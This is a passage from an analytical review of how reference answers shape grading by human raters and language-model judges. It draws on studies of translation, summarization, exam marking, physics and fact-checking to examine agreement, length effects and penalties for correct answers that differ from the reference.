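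Raters who work from the source make mistakes too. When Läubli and colleagues had people rank translations while they could see the Chinese source, two professional translators agreed with each other more (kappa 0.254) than non-experts did (0.13), and they saw a wider gap between the human and the best machine version. Context also mattered. Professional translators who judged isolated sentences for accuracy of meaning preferred the machine in 49.5% of cases and the human in 41.4%. When the same translators judged whole documents, they preferred the machine in 37.0% of cases and the human in 52.0%. So dropping the reference removes one source of error but makes the result depend more on the raters' skill and on how much text they see.

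### Summaries: four ways to rate the same text

In summarization, the original article corresponds to the Chinese text, and a reference summary is one person's choice of what matters in it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of rating twelve systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a system's average score and the average length of its summaries.

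| Method | What raters saw | What they judged | Agreement | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | The summary | How good it seemed | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Document | The summary and the article | How well it captured the key points | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Reference | The summary and a reference summary | How similar their information was | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Content units | The summary, the reference and a list of facts from it | Whether each fact appeared | 0.76 | −0.30 |

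The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. The figure for content units comes from a larger collection of summaries that Liu and colleagues rated with that method.

In the first three methods, raters gave scores from 1 to 5. The content-unit method works differently. The researchers first broke each reference summary into small facts, and crowd workers then ticked the ones they found in the system's summary. The basic score is the share of facts present. Since a long summary can collect more facts simply by saying more, Liu and colleagues also reduced the score of any summary longer than the reference:

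score = (facts present / facts in the reference) × exp[(1 − summary length / reference length) / 2]

If a reference has 10 facts in 50 words, and a summary covers 6 of them in 70 words, the basic score is 0.6. The length factor of exp(−0.2), or 0.82, lowers it to 0.49. If the summary includes an important fact that the reference omits, that fact adds nothing to the score, and the words used to state it can lower the score.

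In the first method, raters only imagined that the text summarised some longer article, so their scores measure what people like before they know what the summary should cover. These raters couldn't judge coverage, yet their averages for the twelve systems correlated at 0.926 with those from raters who had the article. Liu and colleagues suspected that people who had the article were still scoring largely by their prior preferences. In a small follow-up with four raters, a person's document-based score correlated more strongly with their own no-context score (0.404) than with other people's document-based scores (0.188). Longer summaries did well under both methods. This may be partly fair when raters have the article, because a longer summary can cover more of it, but raters without the article couldn't know whether the extra sentences were important.

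A reference removed this preference but introduced another standard. Average reference-based scores correlated at −0.247 with average document-based scores, and the correlation for individual summaries was 0.070. These results don't prove that the reference distorted anyone's judgment, because the question had changed too. Liu and colleagues asked one set of raters about the article's key points and the other about similarity to the reference, telling the second set to ignore whether the wording matched. Still, the two questions produced different answers, while using similarity to a reference as a measure of quality assumes that the answers are roughly the same.

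The choice of method could reverse a ranking. In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues included GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI. Unlike BART and BRIO, GPT-3 had no special training on these news summaries. T0 is another general model, trained on many tasks.

| Summaries by | No context | Document | Reference | Content units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
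| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Reference writers | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first with raters who had the article and last with those who had the reference. Raters who didn't know which summaries were the references scored the references lowest of all. Raters who used the references as the standard were therefore rewarding resemblance to the summaries that other raters had liked least. This favored BART and BRIO, which had been trained on reference summaries of the same kind. The references' low scores may reflect raters' preference for longer summaries as much as the references' quality, because the references averaged 55 words and every system in the first comparison wrote more.

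### Priming

A reference can also influence raters by drawing their attention to particular features of an answer, an effect psychologists call priming. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, observed it with a list of errors instead of a reference answer. Crowd workers rated summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models, along with human-written texts from the same collections. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as irrelevance, repetition and false statements, before giving an overall score.

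The errors were more closely related to the overall scores in the group that had checked for them. Part of this would happen without priming, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who dislikes a text may both find more errors in it and score it lower. This problem affects the average scores less. Raters without the error list scored Falcon 40B highest, at 3.79, and MPT 30B at 3.76. Raters who had used the list gave Falcon 3.66 and MPT 3.77. Falcon's texts had more errors of relevance, formatting and consistency with the request, so it makes sense that raters scored them lower after looking for such errors. The human-written texts fell from 3.62 to 3.50, and from third place to last.

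These shifts are small, and the primed scores aren't necessarily worse. Raters who check for errors may notice real faults that others miss. A reference risks priming raters for whatever its writer happened to include. A marker who has just read a solution by one method will look for that method's steps.

Hosking and colleagues also found that when raters judge a response poorly on one criterion, they rate it lower on others. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither depends on the request. Raters who notice that an answer differs from a reference might likewise begin to doubt its facts.

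### Model answers and exam scripts

Experiments that compare how people rate language-model answers with and without a reference are hard to find. Muller, Soldaini and colleagues (2021) made one such comparison in *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation*, while testing a system that answered questions in five languages. Crowd workers had written a full-sentence answer to each question from a Wikipedia passage, and raters then voted on whether the system's answer was correct. Raters who saw the human-written answer worked much faster and agreed with each other more than raters who had source documents, the usual practice.

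That is a gain in speed and consistency, but it doesn't show whether the votes became more accurate, or more or less generous. A reference could certainly help on factual questions. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had crowd workers check ordinary model answers for factual errors. The workers found errors in 4.3% of the answers, while the researchers, who checked a sample carefully, found them in 20.3%. When the models wrote in an assertive tone, the workers found errors in 2.2% and the researchers in 24.6%. A correct reference would give raters something other than tone to go by, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test one.

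Exam boards have tried something similar with markers. *'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes an experiment with examiners of GCSE English, which pupils in England take at sixteen. The mark scheme described several levels of performance and gave a band of marks for each. Some examiners had only the scheme. Others also received scripts that the chief examiner had marked, with an explanation of the marks. These examples came from the middle of a band for one group and from the bottom of a band for another.

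The examples did not significantly affect accuracy, which the researchers measured as the distance from the chief examiner's marks. But the examiners who had mid-band examples marked more strictly than the others. They may have treated a typical script as the minimum for its band and moved weaker scripts into the band below. *What makes marking reliable*, a later summary of the research by AQA, one of the exam boards involved, also reports that the examples did not improve reliability.

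In a survey after a second experiment, 35 history examiners rated the usefulness of marked scripts at 5.4 out of 7 on average, and that of the mark scheme at 6.25. Together with the English experiment, this suggests that an example can move marks up or down without making them more accurate, and that raters' confidence in an aid is weak evidence that it works. It doesn't show that a model answer would be useless to someone with no other guide, because marked scripts are not model answers and every examiner in the English experiment had a mark scheme.

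We therefore have to infer from related tasks how a reference affects the scores people give language-model answers. On questions with one acceptable answer, a correct reference should make raters more consistent and help them catch confidently stated mistakes. On open-ended requests, the summary results suggest that a reference will lower the scores of answers that select different material from it, even good ones. Translation falls between these cases because the content is fixed but the wording is not, and differences in wording alone seem to do little harm there. None of this evidence supports a general rule that references make human raters stricter or more lenient.

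### Agreement is not accuracy

In the study by Muller and colleagues, five people checked each written answer, and at least three had to judge it correct. One published example still gives 1645 as the end of the English Civil War, although the fighting went on until 1651. Raters who trust this reference will all agree in wrongly rejecting the answer 1651. If they had to look the date up instead, they would disagree more often, but some would accept the correct answer.

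A simple model shows how a reference can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Suppose that each score is the sum of three independent parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error comes from the reference and affects everyone who uses it. Let true quality have a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of b and the individual error a variance of e. Then

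correlation between two raters = (1 + b) / (1 + b + e)

correlation of an average of n raters with true quality = 1 / √(1 + b + e/n)

The shared error b pushes two raters' scores in the same direction, so it raises the first correlation, but it always lowers the second. The table compares raters who have no reference, a good one, or a poor one. Both references halve the individual error, but the poor one adds more shared error than the good one. The variances are invented for illustration.

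| Condition | b | e | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Good reference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Poor reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Raters agree most when they are given the poor reference. It leaves a single rater no more accurate than before and makes a panel of five clearly less accurate, because averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones. With language-model judges on MT-Bench, a shared reference also raised agreement more than accuracy.

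Raters can also share errors that don't come from a reference. *Examiners annotations*, an article about the notes that exam markers write on scripts, cites an argument that earlier markers' notes sway later markers where the mark scheme leaves them unsure. Two markers may then agree because one has read the other's comments. A more objective task doesn't solve the problem either. The content-unit method had by far the highest agreement in the summary study, because people can easily tell whether a particular fact appears in a text, but its scores had almost no relation to those of raters who had read the article. Liu and colleagues themselves caution that high agreement need not mean correctness.

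Giving raters different references can reveal a shared error that stays hidden when they all use the same one. In the model, if two equally poor references have unrelated errors, raters who use different references correlate at 1/(1 + b + e), or 0.50, while raters who use the same one correlate at 0.75. Fomicheva and Specia's design allowed this comparison, and they found a small gap. Where only one reference exists, some raters can work from the source material instead.

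## Do graders reward answers that resemble the reference in wording, style or length?

An answer may resemble the reference simply because both are right. To test whether graders reward the resemblance itself, an experimenter has to vary how closely the two match without changing the answer's quality. They can rewrite the answer to look more like the reference, or keep the answer and use a different reference.

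*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach. Its test, ComplexEval, has two parts. The basic part covers many kinds of task with light rewriting, and the advanced part covers three harder tasks and uses one kind of rewriting at a time.

### Weak answers rewritten to look like the reference

The basic part has 1,056 pairs of answers to requests of twelve types, such as open questions, code and translation. The pairs come from an existing collection that records which answer is better. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference for each request, and GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the weaker answer to look more like the reference. The prompt for open questions allowed at most three changes, such as adopting a few of the reference's terms or introducing a list in the same way. GPT-4o-mini was supposed to keep the facts and reasoning unchanged.

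Six judges scored every answer separately, and the researchers compared the two scores in each pair, treating scores within half a point as a tie. Having the reference raised accuracy by 0.57 to 4.74 percentage points on the original pairs but lowered it by 0.19 to 4.50 percentage points on the rewritten pairs. The table gives the accuracy of four of the judges in percent.

| Judge | Original pairs, no reference | Original pairs, reference | Rewritten pairs, no reference | Rewritten pairs, reference |
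|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | 70.64 | 56.72 | 56.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62 | 72.62 | 62.10 | 60.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32 | 72.89 | 64.31 | 59.81 |
| o4-mini | 73.58 | 76.33 | 64.90 | 63.90 |

Even without a reference, GPT-4o-mini lost 10.8 points of accuracy when it graded rewritten pairs instead of original ones, and the other three judges lost 6.5 to 8.7. Each judge's loss was more than half of its loss with the reference. A judge can't reward similarity to a text it wasn't given, so the rewriting probably made the weaker answers better, or at least more attractive. Either is plausible, because the original answers came mostly from small models and the rewriting prompt required GPT-4o-mini to preserve only 70% of the factual content. Li and colleagues don't describe any check by people that the quality had stayed the same. If a rewrite picked up a correct fact from the reference,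 a judge with the reference was right to give it more credit, but the test counted that as an error.

Some of the losses are also tiny. A fall of 0.19 points is two pairs out of 1,056. If adding the reference changed the verdict on 15% of pairs, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 1.2 points, which is as much as QwQ and o4-mini lost.

A better measure is how much the reference's benefit fell when the weaker answers were rewritten to resemble it. For GPT-4o-mini, a gain of 3.12 points became a loss of 0.19, a drop of 3.3 points. The drop was 3.8 for o4-mini, 5.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 5.2 for QwQ and 6.4 for DeepSeek-V3, whose gain of 4.74 became a loss of 1.66. Noise is unlikely to explain drops this large across all five judges. However, the judges may have responded to content the rewriter copied from the reference rather than to the reference's style.

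Two design choices affect the size of these numbers. First, Li and colleagues tried the rewriting on 40 pairs of each task type, then drew most heavily on the four types where accuracy changed most and took only four samples from the four types where it changed least. An ordinary mix of tasks would probably show a smaller effect. Second, the numbers depend on what counts as a tie. On original pairs, DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.57 points from the reference under the half-point rule, but 5.73 points when only identical scores counted as ties. The same change reduced GPT-4o-mini's gain from 3.12 points to 0.59. Rankings of the judges by how much a reference helps or harms them can therefore change with the tie rule.

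### Copying the style, copying the solution

The advanced part has 400 single answers in mathematics, role-play and creative writing, which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote. In mathematics, the judge sees the official solution to an Olympiad problem and must locate the error in a flawed solution. To test for format bias, DeepSeek-R1 restated the flawed solution with the official solution's notation, order of argument and pace. To test for solution fixation, it rewrote the flawed solution to use the official one's theorems and proof structure. In both cases, it was told to keep every error in its original step. The judge fails if it located the error before the rewriting but not after.

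Role-play and writing have no single error to find, so the judge fails on these tasks if its score rises by a set amount, 10 points for role-play and 0.5 for writing. In role-play, models act out scenes from novels, and the reference is the book's dialogue. The style version adds surface details from that dialogue, such as props and mannerisms, and the solution version adds two to four of its main events. Each cell of the table gives the failure rate for unaltered answers, then for answers with the reference's style added, then for answers with its solution added. The first rate is a baseline for how unstable a judge is on unchanged answers.

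| Judge | Mathematics | Role-play | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 / 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.12 / 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.27 / 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.15 / 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.19 / 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 / 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.04 / 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.11 / 0.27 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.28 / 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 / 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.13 / 0.30 / 0.43 | 0.08 / 0.22 / 0.53 |

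Copying the reference's style raised GPT-4o-mini's failure rate in mathematics from 0.08 to 0.55. This format bias was unusually large; the other judges' failure rates rose by 0.13 to 0.24. Every judge except GPT-4o-mini failed more often in all three tasks when the answer had the reference's solution than when it had only the reference's style.

The mathematics results include no comparison with judges who graded without a reference. Any judge may find a flawed step harder to spot in a polished proof, and DeepSeek-R1 may sometimes have repaired or moved an error despite its instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that judges overvalue formulaic expressions such as "therefore". That would be a general bias towards formal mathematical prose, which a judge could have even without a reference. Rewriting alone caused much of the decline in judges' performance in the basic part, so it probably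 caused some of the decline here too.

For writing tasks, the solution test measures whether adding the reference's events raises the score. In one example, the landlord of a design studio comforts a passing traveler. The rewriter turned the traveler into a troubled woman with a blank journal, who fills it and leaves in better spirits, as in the reference. QwQ raised the story's score from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues regard the new version as worse because it spells out what the original only suggested. Other readers might prefer it, since the original has very little plot. No panel of readers compared the two. The references are model-written stories that a group of judge models ranked first.

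In role-play, the scoring instructions tell the judge to deduct points when characters react differently from the reference dialogue, so a judge that gives a higher score when the reference's events are added may just be following instructions. Solution fixation also includes marking down a good story that takes a different course from the reference, and neither test shows whether judges do this.

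### Are reasoning models more susceptible?

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are more easily misled by references and rubrics than ordinary models. They compared QwQ with Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, pairing each reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same developer.

The role-play results support them. Copying the style raised the failure rate by 0.17 or 0.18 for the two reasoning models, against 0.08 or less for their non-reasoning counterparts, and the gap was wider for copied events. DeepSeek-R1 might have favoured these answers because it had rewritten them, but QwQ showed the same pattern without having done so. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. In mathematics, QwQ failed less often than Qwen2.5-32B on solutions in the reference's style (0.27 against 0.40), although its baseline was also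 lower. In the basic part, DeepSeek-R1 lost more accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 when it had the reference, but QwQ and o4-mini lost less. The reference's benefit shrank most for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for current models, most of which reason at length.

ComplexEval also tests rubrics. On the original pairs, a rubric changed accuracy by −0.25 to +3.28 points. GPT-4o-mini then padded the weaker answers to satisfy the rubric, for example with trivial facts and cautious phrases, and on these answers the rubric lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 2.21 points. In creative writing, rewrites that exploited gaps in the rubric raised failure rates by 0.08 to 0.12. Rewrites that aimed to improve a single criterion raised them by 0.14 to 0.26, which the researchers attribute to judges giving similar scores on every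 criterion. Another test used character profiles and added stereotyped behaviour to role-play dialogues. Li and colleagues call its effect strong, but failure rates rose by only 0.02 to 0.07. In dialogues with 20 planted flaws, judges who checked a long list of criteria all together reported no more than about 15. Checking the criteria separately removed that limit, but judges then reported one or two flaws even where there were none.

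An answer that resembles the reference doesn't always get a high mark. When Thakur and colleagues had judges grade an exact copy of one of the reference answers, some still gave the wrong verdict. When the prompt listed several references, their order also affected most of the smaller judges.

### The same answer with a different reference

Changing the reference while keeping the answer the same avoids the main weakness of ComplexEval, because the answer's quality can't change. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) did this with a collection of customer-service messages in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked the personal information in each message, such as names and phone numbers. The company that built the collection combined their labels into one reference, and an expert later relabelled about a tenth of the messages from scratch.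 The researchers therefore had two references for 2,628 messages, and they scored each annotator's unchanged labels against both.

The score was F₁, which combines precision and recall:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label counted as correct only if it covered exactly the same characters as the reference's label and named the same type of information. If the reference marks "Dr Anna Lee" and a phone number, and an annotator marks "Anna Lee" and the same phone number, only one of the two labels matches, so precision, recall and F₁ are all 0.5. If the reference had left out the title, F₁ would be 1, even though the annotator understood the message equally well in both cases. Most of the real disagreements were about which characters to mark, as in this example. When the annotators marked the same characters, they also agreed on the type at least 95% of the time.

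| Scored labels | Original reference | Expert's reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |

A led B by 2.83 points with the original reference, but the two were level with the expert's. In Hindi, A's score changed by 7.55 points, and A went from leading B by 3.97 points to trailing by 1.30, though the second margin is small enough to be chance.

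This happened because the company's software, by default, nearly always kept A's labels when the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the disagreement. A therefore gained points from a reference that included A's own labels. The original reference matched A's labels exactly on 83.4% of messages and B's on 76.1%, while the expert's reference matched each annotator's labels on about 70.5%.

A little algebra shows how a reference can favour its source even if the source is no better than anyone else. Let d be the share of items on which two people give different but equally good answers, and let q be the share of those items on which the reference follows the first person. If the reference follows the second person on the rest, then

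first person's score = (1 − d) + dq

second person's score = (1 − d) + d(1 − q)

and the gap between them is d(2q − 1). It vanishes when q is one half. With d = 0.2 and q = 0.75, the scores are 0.95 and 0.85, a gap of ten points between two people of equal skill. If q = 1, because one of them wrote the reference alone, the gap is twenty points.

These are human labels scored by an exact-match rule, so the 4.95 points can't be used to estimate how far a language-model judge's marks would move. Kulshreshtha and colleagues at Centific also couldn't fully separate self-copying from other differences between the references. They repeated the analysis on messages where the original reference copied neither annotator. A's lead disappeared, but only 135 messages were left and the interval ran from about −4.5 to +4.5 points.

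Still, the mechanism applies to any reference that comes from one source. References written by a model follow patterns in where they start, what they include and how they set out lists. The model's own answers follow the same patterns, and answers from models trained on its output may too. A grader who treats these patterns as part of the standard will favour answers that share them, even unintentionally. It is therefore risky to use one model's references to compare it with other models, even if every reference is correct.

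### References that all sound alike

Using several writers doesn't help much if they all write the same way. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied this problem in machine translation in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, a style known as translationese, which reads less naturally than text composed in the target language. When these translations are used as references, BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gives higher scores to machine translations that also keep the original's structure.

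Freitag and colleagues asked professional linguists to paraphrase German reference translations of English news. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists changed little and the scores barely moved. The researchers then told them to change the wording and structure as much as they could without changing the meaning, and compared BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems with human raters' ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Paraphrasing the standard reference raised tau from 0.72 to 0.79, and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the previous year's translations.

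The improvement was clearest among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's system first of the top seven. By BLEU score, it came sixth with the standard reference and first with the paraphrased one. Another comparison used three systems that differed in how natural their output was. The right-hand columns give BLEU scores.

| System | Human rating | Standard reference | Paraphrased reference |
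|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on translated text only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic correction of style | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra natural German text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scores against the standard reference put the worst system first. Scores against the paraphrased one put the systems in the right order, although only by margins of 0.2. These scores are much lower because few word sequences still match after such heavy rewriting, but those that do are more informative. With standard references, the most common four-item match for Facebook's system was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With paraphrased ones, the top matches included a place name and the strength of an earthquake.

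Adding references worked less well than changing their style. BLEU with two standard references had a tau of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 for the better of the two alone, and adding both paraphrases left it at 0.75. Answers could still get most of their score from matching the familiar phrasing in the standard references. The paraphrased references also had slightly lower accuracy ratings than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 for the main one), so the most accurate reference isn't always the best one to score with.

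BLEU can only count matching words, whereas people and language models can recognise the same meaning in different words. The human raters in the experiments by Ma and colleagues mostly did so, so paraphrased references should make less difference to their ratings than to BLEU scores. A paraphrased reference is at least a useful check on a language-model judge. If an answer's score falls when the reference is rewritten in a different style, the answer had been gaining marks for matching the original style.

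Answer B to the thrown-ball question copies the reference's layout but drops the factor of 2 and gets 40 m. To check whether the grader rewards that layout, we can rewrite the reference in prose, using s instead of h for height, and keep the physics the same. B no longer resembles the reference, but it has the same error and deserves the same partial credit, so any marks it loses were for layout. With either reference, B's wrong result can help the grader notice the error. The error would be harder to catch if B wrote v² = u² − gh but still finished with h = u²/2g = 20 m, because its last line would then match the reference too. That version is closer to the ComplexEval mathematics test, where the judge has to find a bad step in a solution that looks like the official one.

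### Does the reference set an expected length?

The reference also gives a grader an idea of how long an answer should be. For the ball question, a reference of "20 m" suggests that a number is enough, a worked solution suggests a few lines, and a full response suggests a paragraph or two. Answer D, which is correct and three times as long as the worked solution, would look far too long beside "20 m" and about right beside the full response.

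Some automatic scores explicitly penalise answers that differ in length from the reference. BLEU penalises translations that are shorter than the reference, multiplying the score by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the translation's. A translation 80% as long as the reference keeps exp(−0.25), or 78%, of its score. The content-unit score that Liu and colleagues used for summaries instead penalises extra length. D contains every fact in the worked solution, so its basic score is 1, but it is three times as long, so that score is multiplied by exp[(1 − 3)/2], or 0.37. An answer with half the facts and the same length as the reference would score higher, at 0.5. Penalising extra length makes some sense for summaries, which are meant to be short, but not for explaining physics to a pupil.

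A language-model judge has no such formula, but it can infer from the reference how long an answer should be. In one example from Li and colleagues, a judge grades a scene between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games*. In the reference, Katniss says only that she doesn't believe him. In the model's version, she asks questions and argues. The judge rates her talking as the most serious flaw in the scene, with a severity of 4. Its instructions do ask for comparison with the reference, and saying little may well suit the character better. But the judge is using how much she says in the reference to decide how much she should say.

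Without a reference, graders usually rate longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that when language models judged answers to medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. In multi-turn conversations, the score difference was between 0.68 and 1.23. These comparisons hold the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer constant, but longer answers may still deserve their higher scores because they cover more.

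A reference can reverse this, as it seems to have done for the human raters in the summary study by Liu and colleagues. Those raters were also answering a different question, so the reference's length can't fully explain the reversal. ComplexEval provides little evidence about length because its role-play rewrites could be 5–10% longer than the originals. A score could have risen because of the extra words, the copied details or both.

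A preference for longer or shorter answers can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on the dataset. According to *JudgeProfile* (2026), always picking the wordier answer would match the preference labels 79% of the time in Nectar but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A short reference that steered a judge towards brief answers might therefore seem harmful on Nectar and helpful on PPE Best-of-K, regardless of whether it helped the judge understand the answers. Length can also make judging harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared four judges on six datasets and found that accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three of them.

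To test the effect of length directly, researchers could write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content, then have a judge grade both versions with a short reference, with a long one and with none. If the reference sets the expected length, short versions should score better relative to long ones when the reference is short. Such versions are hard to make. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that expanding an answer may change its fluency or style even if it adds no information. Comparing the same versions across references would largely solve this problem, because a clumsy expansion is equally clumsy whichever reference the judge has.

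For D, the test would use the bare derivation and the version with explanations and checked units. If the explained version scores well when the reference is a full response and badly when the reference is the worked solution, its mark depends on the length of the reference. Whoever set the question can then choose the reference that suits their purpose, or tell the judge to ignore correct material that the reference leaves out.

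## Do graders mark down correct answers that differ from the reference?

Answer A solves the ball problem by energy conservation, a correct method that the reference doesn't use. ComplexEval can't show whether a judge would mark A down, because it measured only how judges respond when an answer moves closer to the reference. To measure how often judges mark down correct answers, researchers need answers that people have already accepted as correct. They can then compare how many of these a judge rejects with the reference and without it.

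### News summaries

Kumar and colleagues at Hosho, a company, made such a count in a preprint from October 2026. They used FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the article. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 632 sentences, 312 of them faithful. It saw each summary alone, with a correct summary written by a person, with the article, or with both.

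| Shown beside the summary | Errors found | Faithful sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

When the judge read only the summary, it flagged nearly everything. Giving it the article made it far more selective and raised its precision by 0.195. Adding the reference summary then lowered precision by 0.160, erasing 82% of that gain. With both the article and the reference, the judge found about 28 more errors than with the article alone, but it also flagged about 120 more faithful sentences.

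Suppose an article about a flood gives the number of people evacuated and the day the river will peak. The reference summary mentions the evacuation but not the peak, and the machine's summary mentions the peak. A judge that checks the machine's summary against the reference calls the claim about the peak unsupported, although the article supports it.

The judge also had the article, so it could have checked each sentence against it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it compared the summary with the reference instead, because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. This is their interpretation, since they measured only the judge's verdicts, but the verdicts are consistent with it. The judge with both texts flagged faithful sentences at a rate much closer to that of the judge with only the reference.

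A judge given only a reference summary did about as badly as a judge given nothing, since the difference between 0.552 and 0.565 is within the noise. The reference did harm when it distracted the judge from the article, and anyone who has the article can avoid this by leaving the reference out.

The percentages for flagged sentences are probably higher than a single run would give, because the judge read each summary three times and a sentence counted as flagged if any run flagged it. If the runs were independent, a judge that flagged 33% of faithful sentences in each run would flag 70% of them at least once. In practice, runs tend to flag the same sentences, so the rate for one run probably lies between those figures. Counting flags from any run affects every row of the table and is unlikely to explain the differences between rows.

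Two repeat runs with the article and the reference gave balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627, so the result is stable for this judge and these summaries. It is unknown whether it holds for other judges, and it may also depend on the prompt (available from the researchers on request). Instructions made a large difference to Shi and colleagues' judges, and a judge told that other summaries can be equally good might flag fewer faithful sentences.

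### Questions with one answer

The same judge did much better with references on HaluEval, a set of factual questions that each come with a correct answer, a false one and a passage of supporting knowledge. On 500 such pairs, its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the passage added, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the passage. Giving it both the passage and the reference raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the passage alone.

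Kumar and colleagues conclude from these results that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. They also point out that part of the HaluEval gain is mechanical, because the correct answer under review repeats the reference and the judge can accept it just by matching the two.

Compared with the passage, the reference raised balanced accuracy by 0.067. About three-quarters of that gain (0.051) came from flagging fewer correct answers (4.4% instead of about 15%), and the other 0.016 came from catching more false ones (88.2% instead of 85.0%). Matching text makes the correct answers easy to recognize, so we can't learn from HaluEval how the judge would treat a correct answer in different words.

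A judge may also grade against an answer of its own. Without any supporting material, this judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it could see the question but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and use that as the standard. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain part of the gap. If they are right, removing the reference doesn't guarantee that a judge will accept answers that differ from its own.

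The rule is a reasonable first guess, but it is based on two datasets that differ in more than the number of acceptable answers. The summaries are longer, and their errors are harder to spot. Lyu and colleagues' results fit the rule only loosely, because human-written responses also helped one of their judges rate open-ended generation.

### Worked solutions in physics

Yeadon and colleagues tested physics marking in a setting where correct answers could differ from the reference. Five leading models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, first without the official solution and then with it. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written all the answers. The researchers measured how far each mark was from the human mark as a share of the marks available, so an error of 0.1 on a ten-mark question is one mark.

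With the solution, every judge's average error fell, for example from 0.120 to 0.065 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.112 to 0.101 for Grok 4.1. But this average combines over-crediting and under-crediting. When human markers gave an answer full marks, a judge could only err by giving too little, so errors on those answers measure under-crediting alone. The table shows the errors in the five judges' mean mark. The second row is calculated from the other two.

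| Answers | Number | Error without solution | Error with solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks from human markers | 652 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| All others | 499 | 0.190 | 0.082 |
| All | 1,151 | 0.127 | 0.083 |

All of the improvement came from wrong or incomplete answers. On fully correct answers, the judges withheld about 8% of the marks whether or not they had the solution. The solution may still have helped them recognise some correct answers and led them to reject others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

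Yeadon and colleagues also looked at the most extreme disagreements, in which all five judges gave full marks and the human markers gave zero, or the reverse. When the judges had the solution, unanimous over-crediting fell from 13 answers to 2, while unanimous under-crediting rose from 9 to 12. The drop is large, but the rise is only three answers and could easily be chance. Like the table, it shows no improvement.

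When they weren't shown the solution, all five judges wrongly accepted an answer that gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4.2 million newtons. That is the weight of the water alone. The question asked for the total force, which includes the air pressing down on the pool and comes to 28 million newtons. The calculation looks correct unless it is compared with the reference answer.

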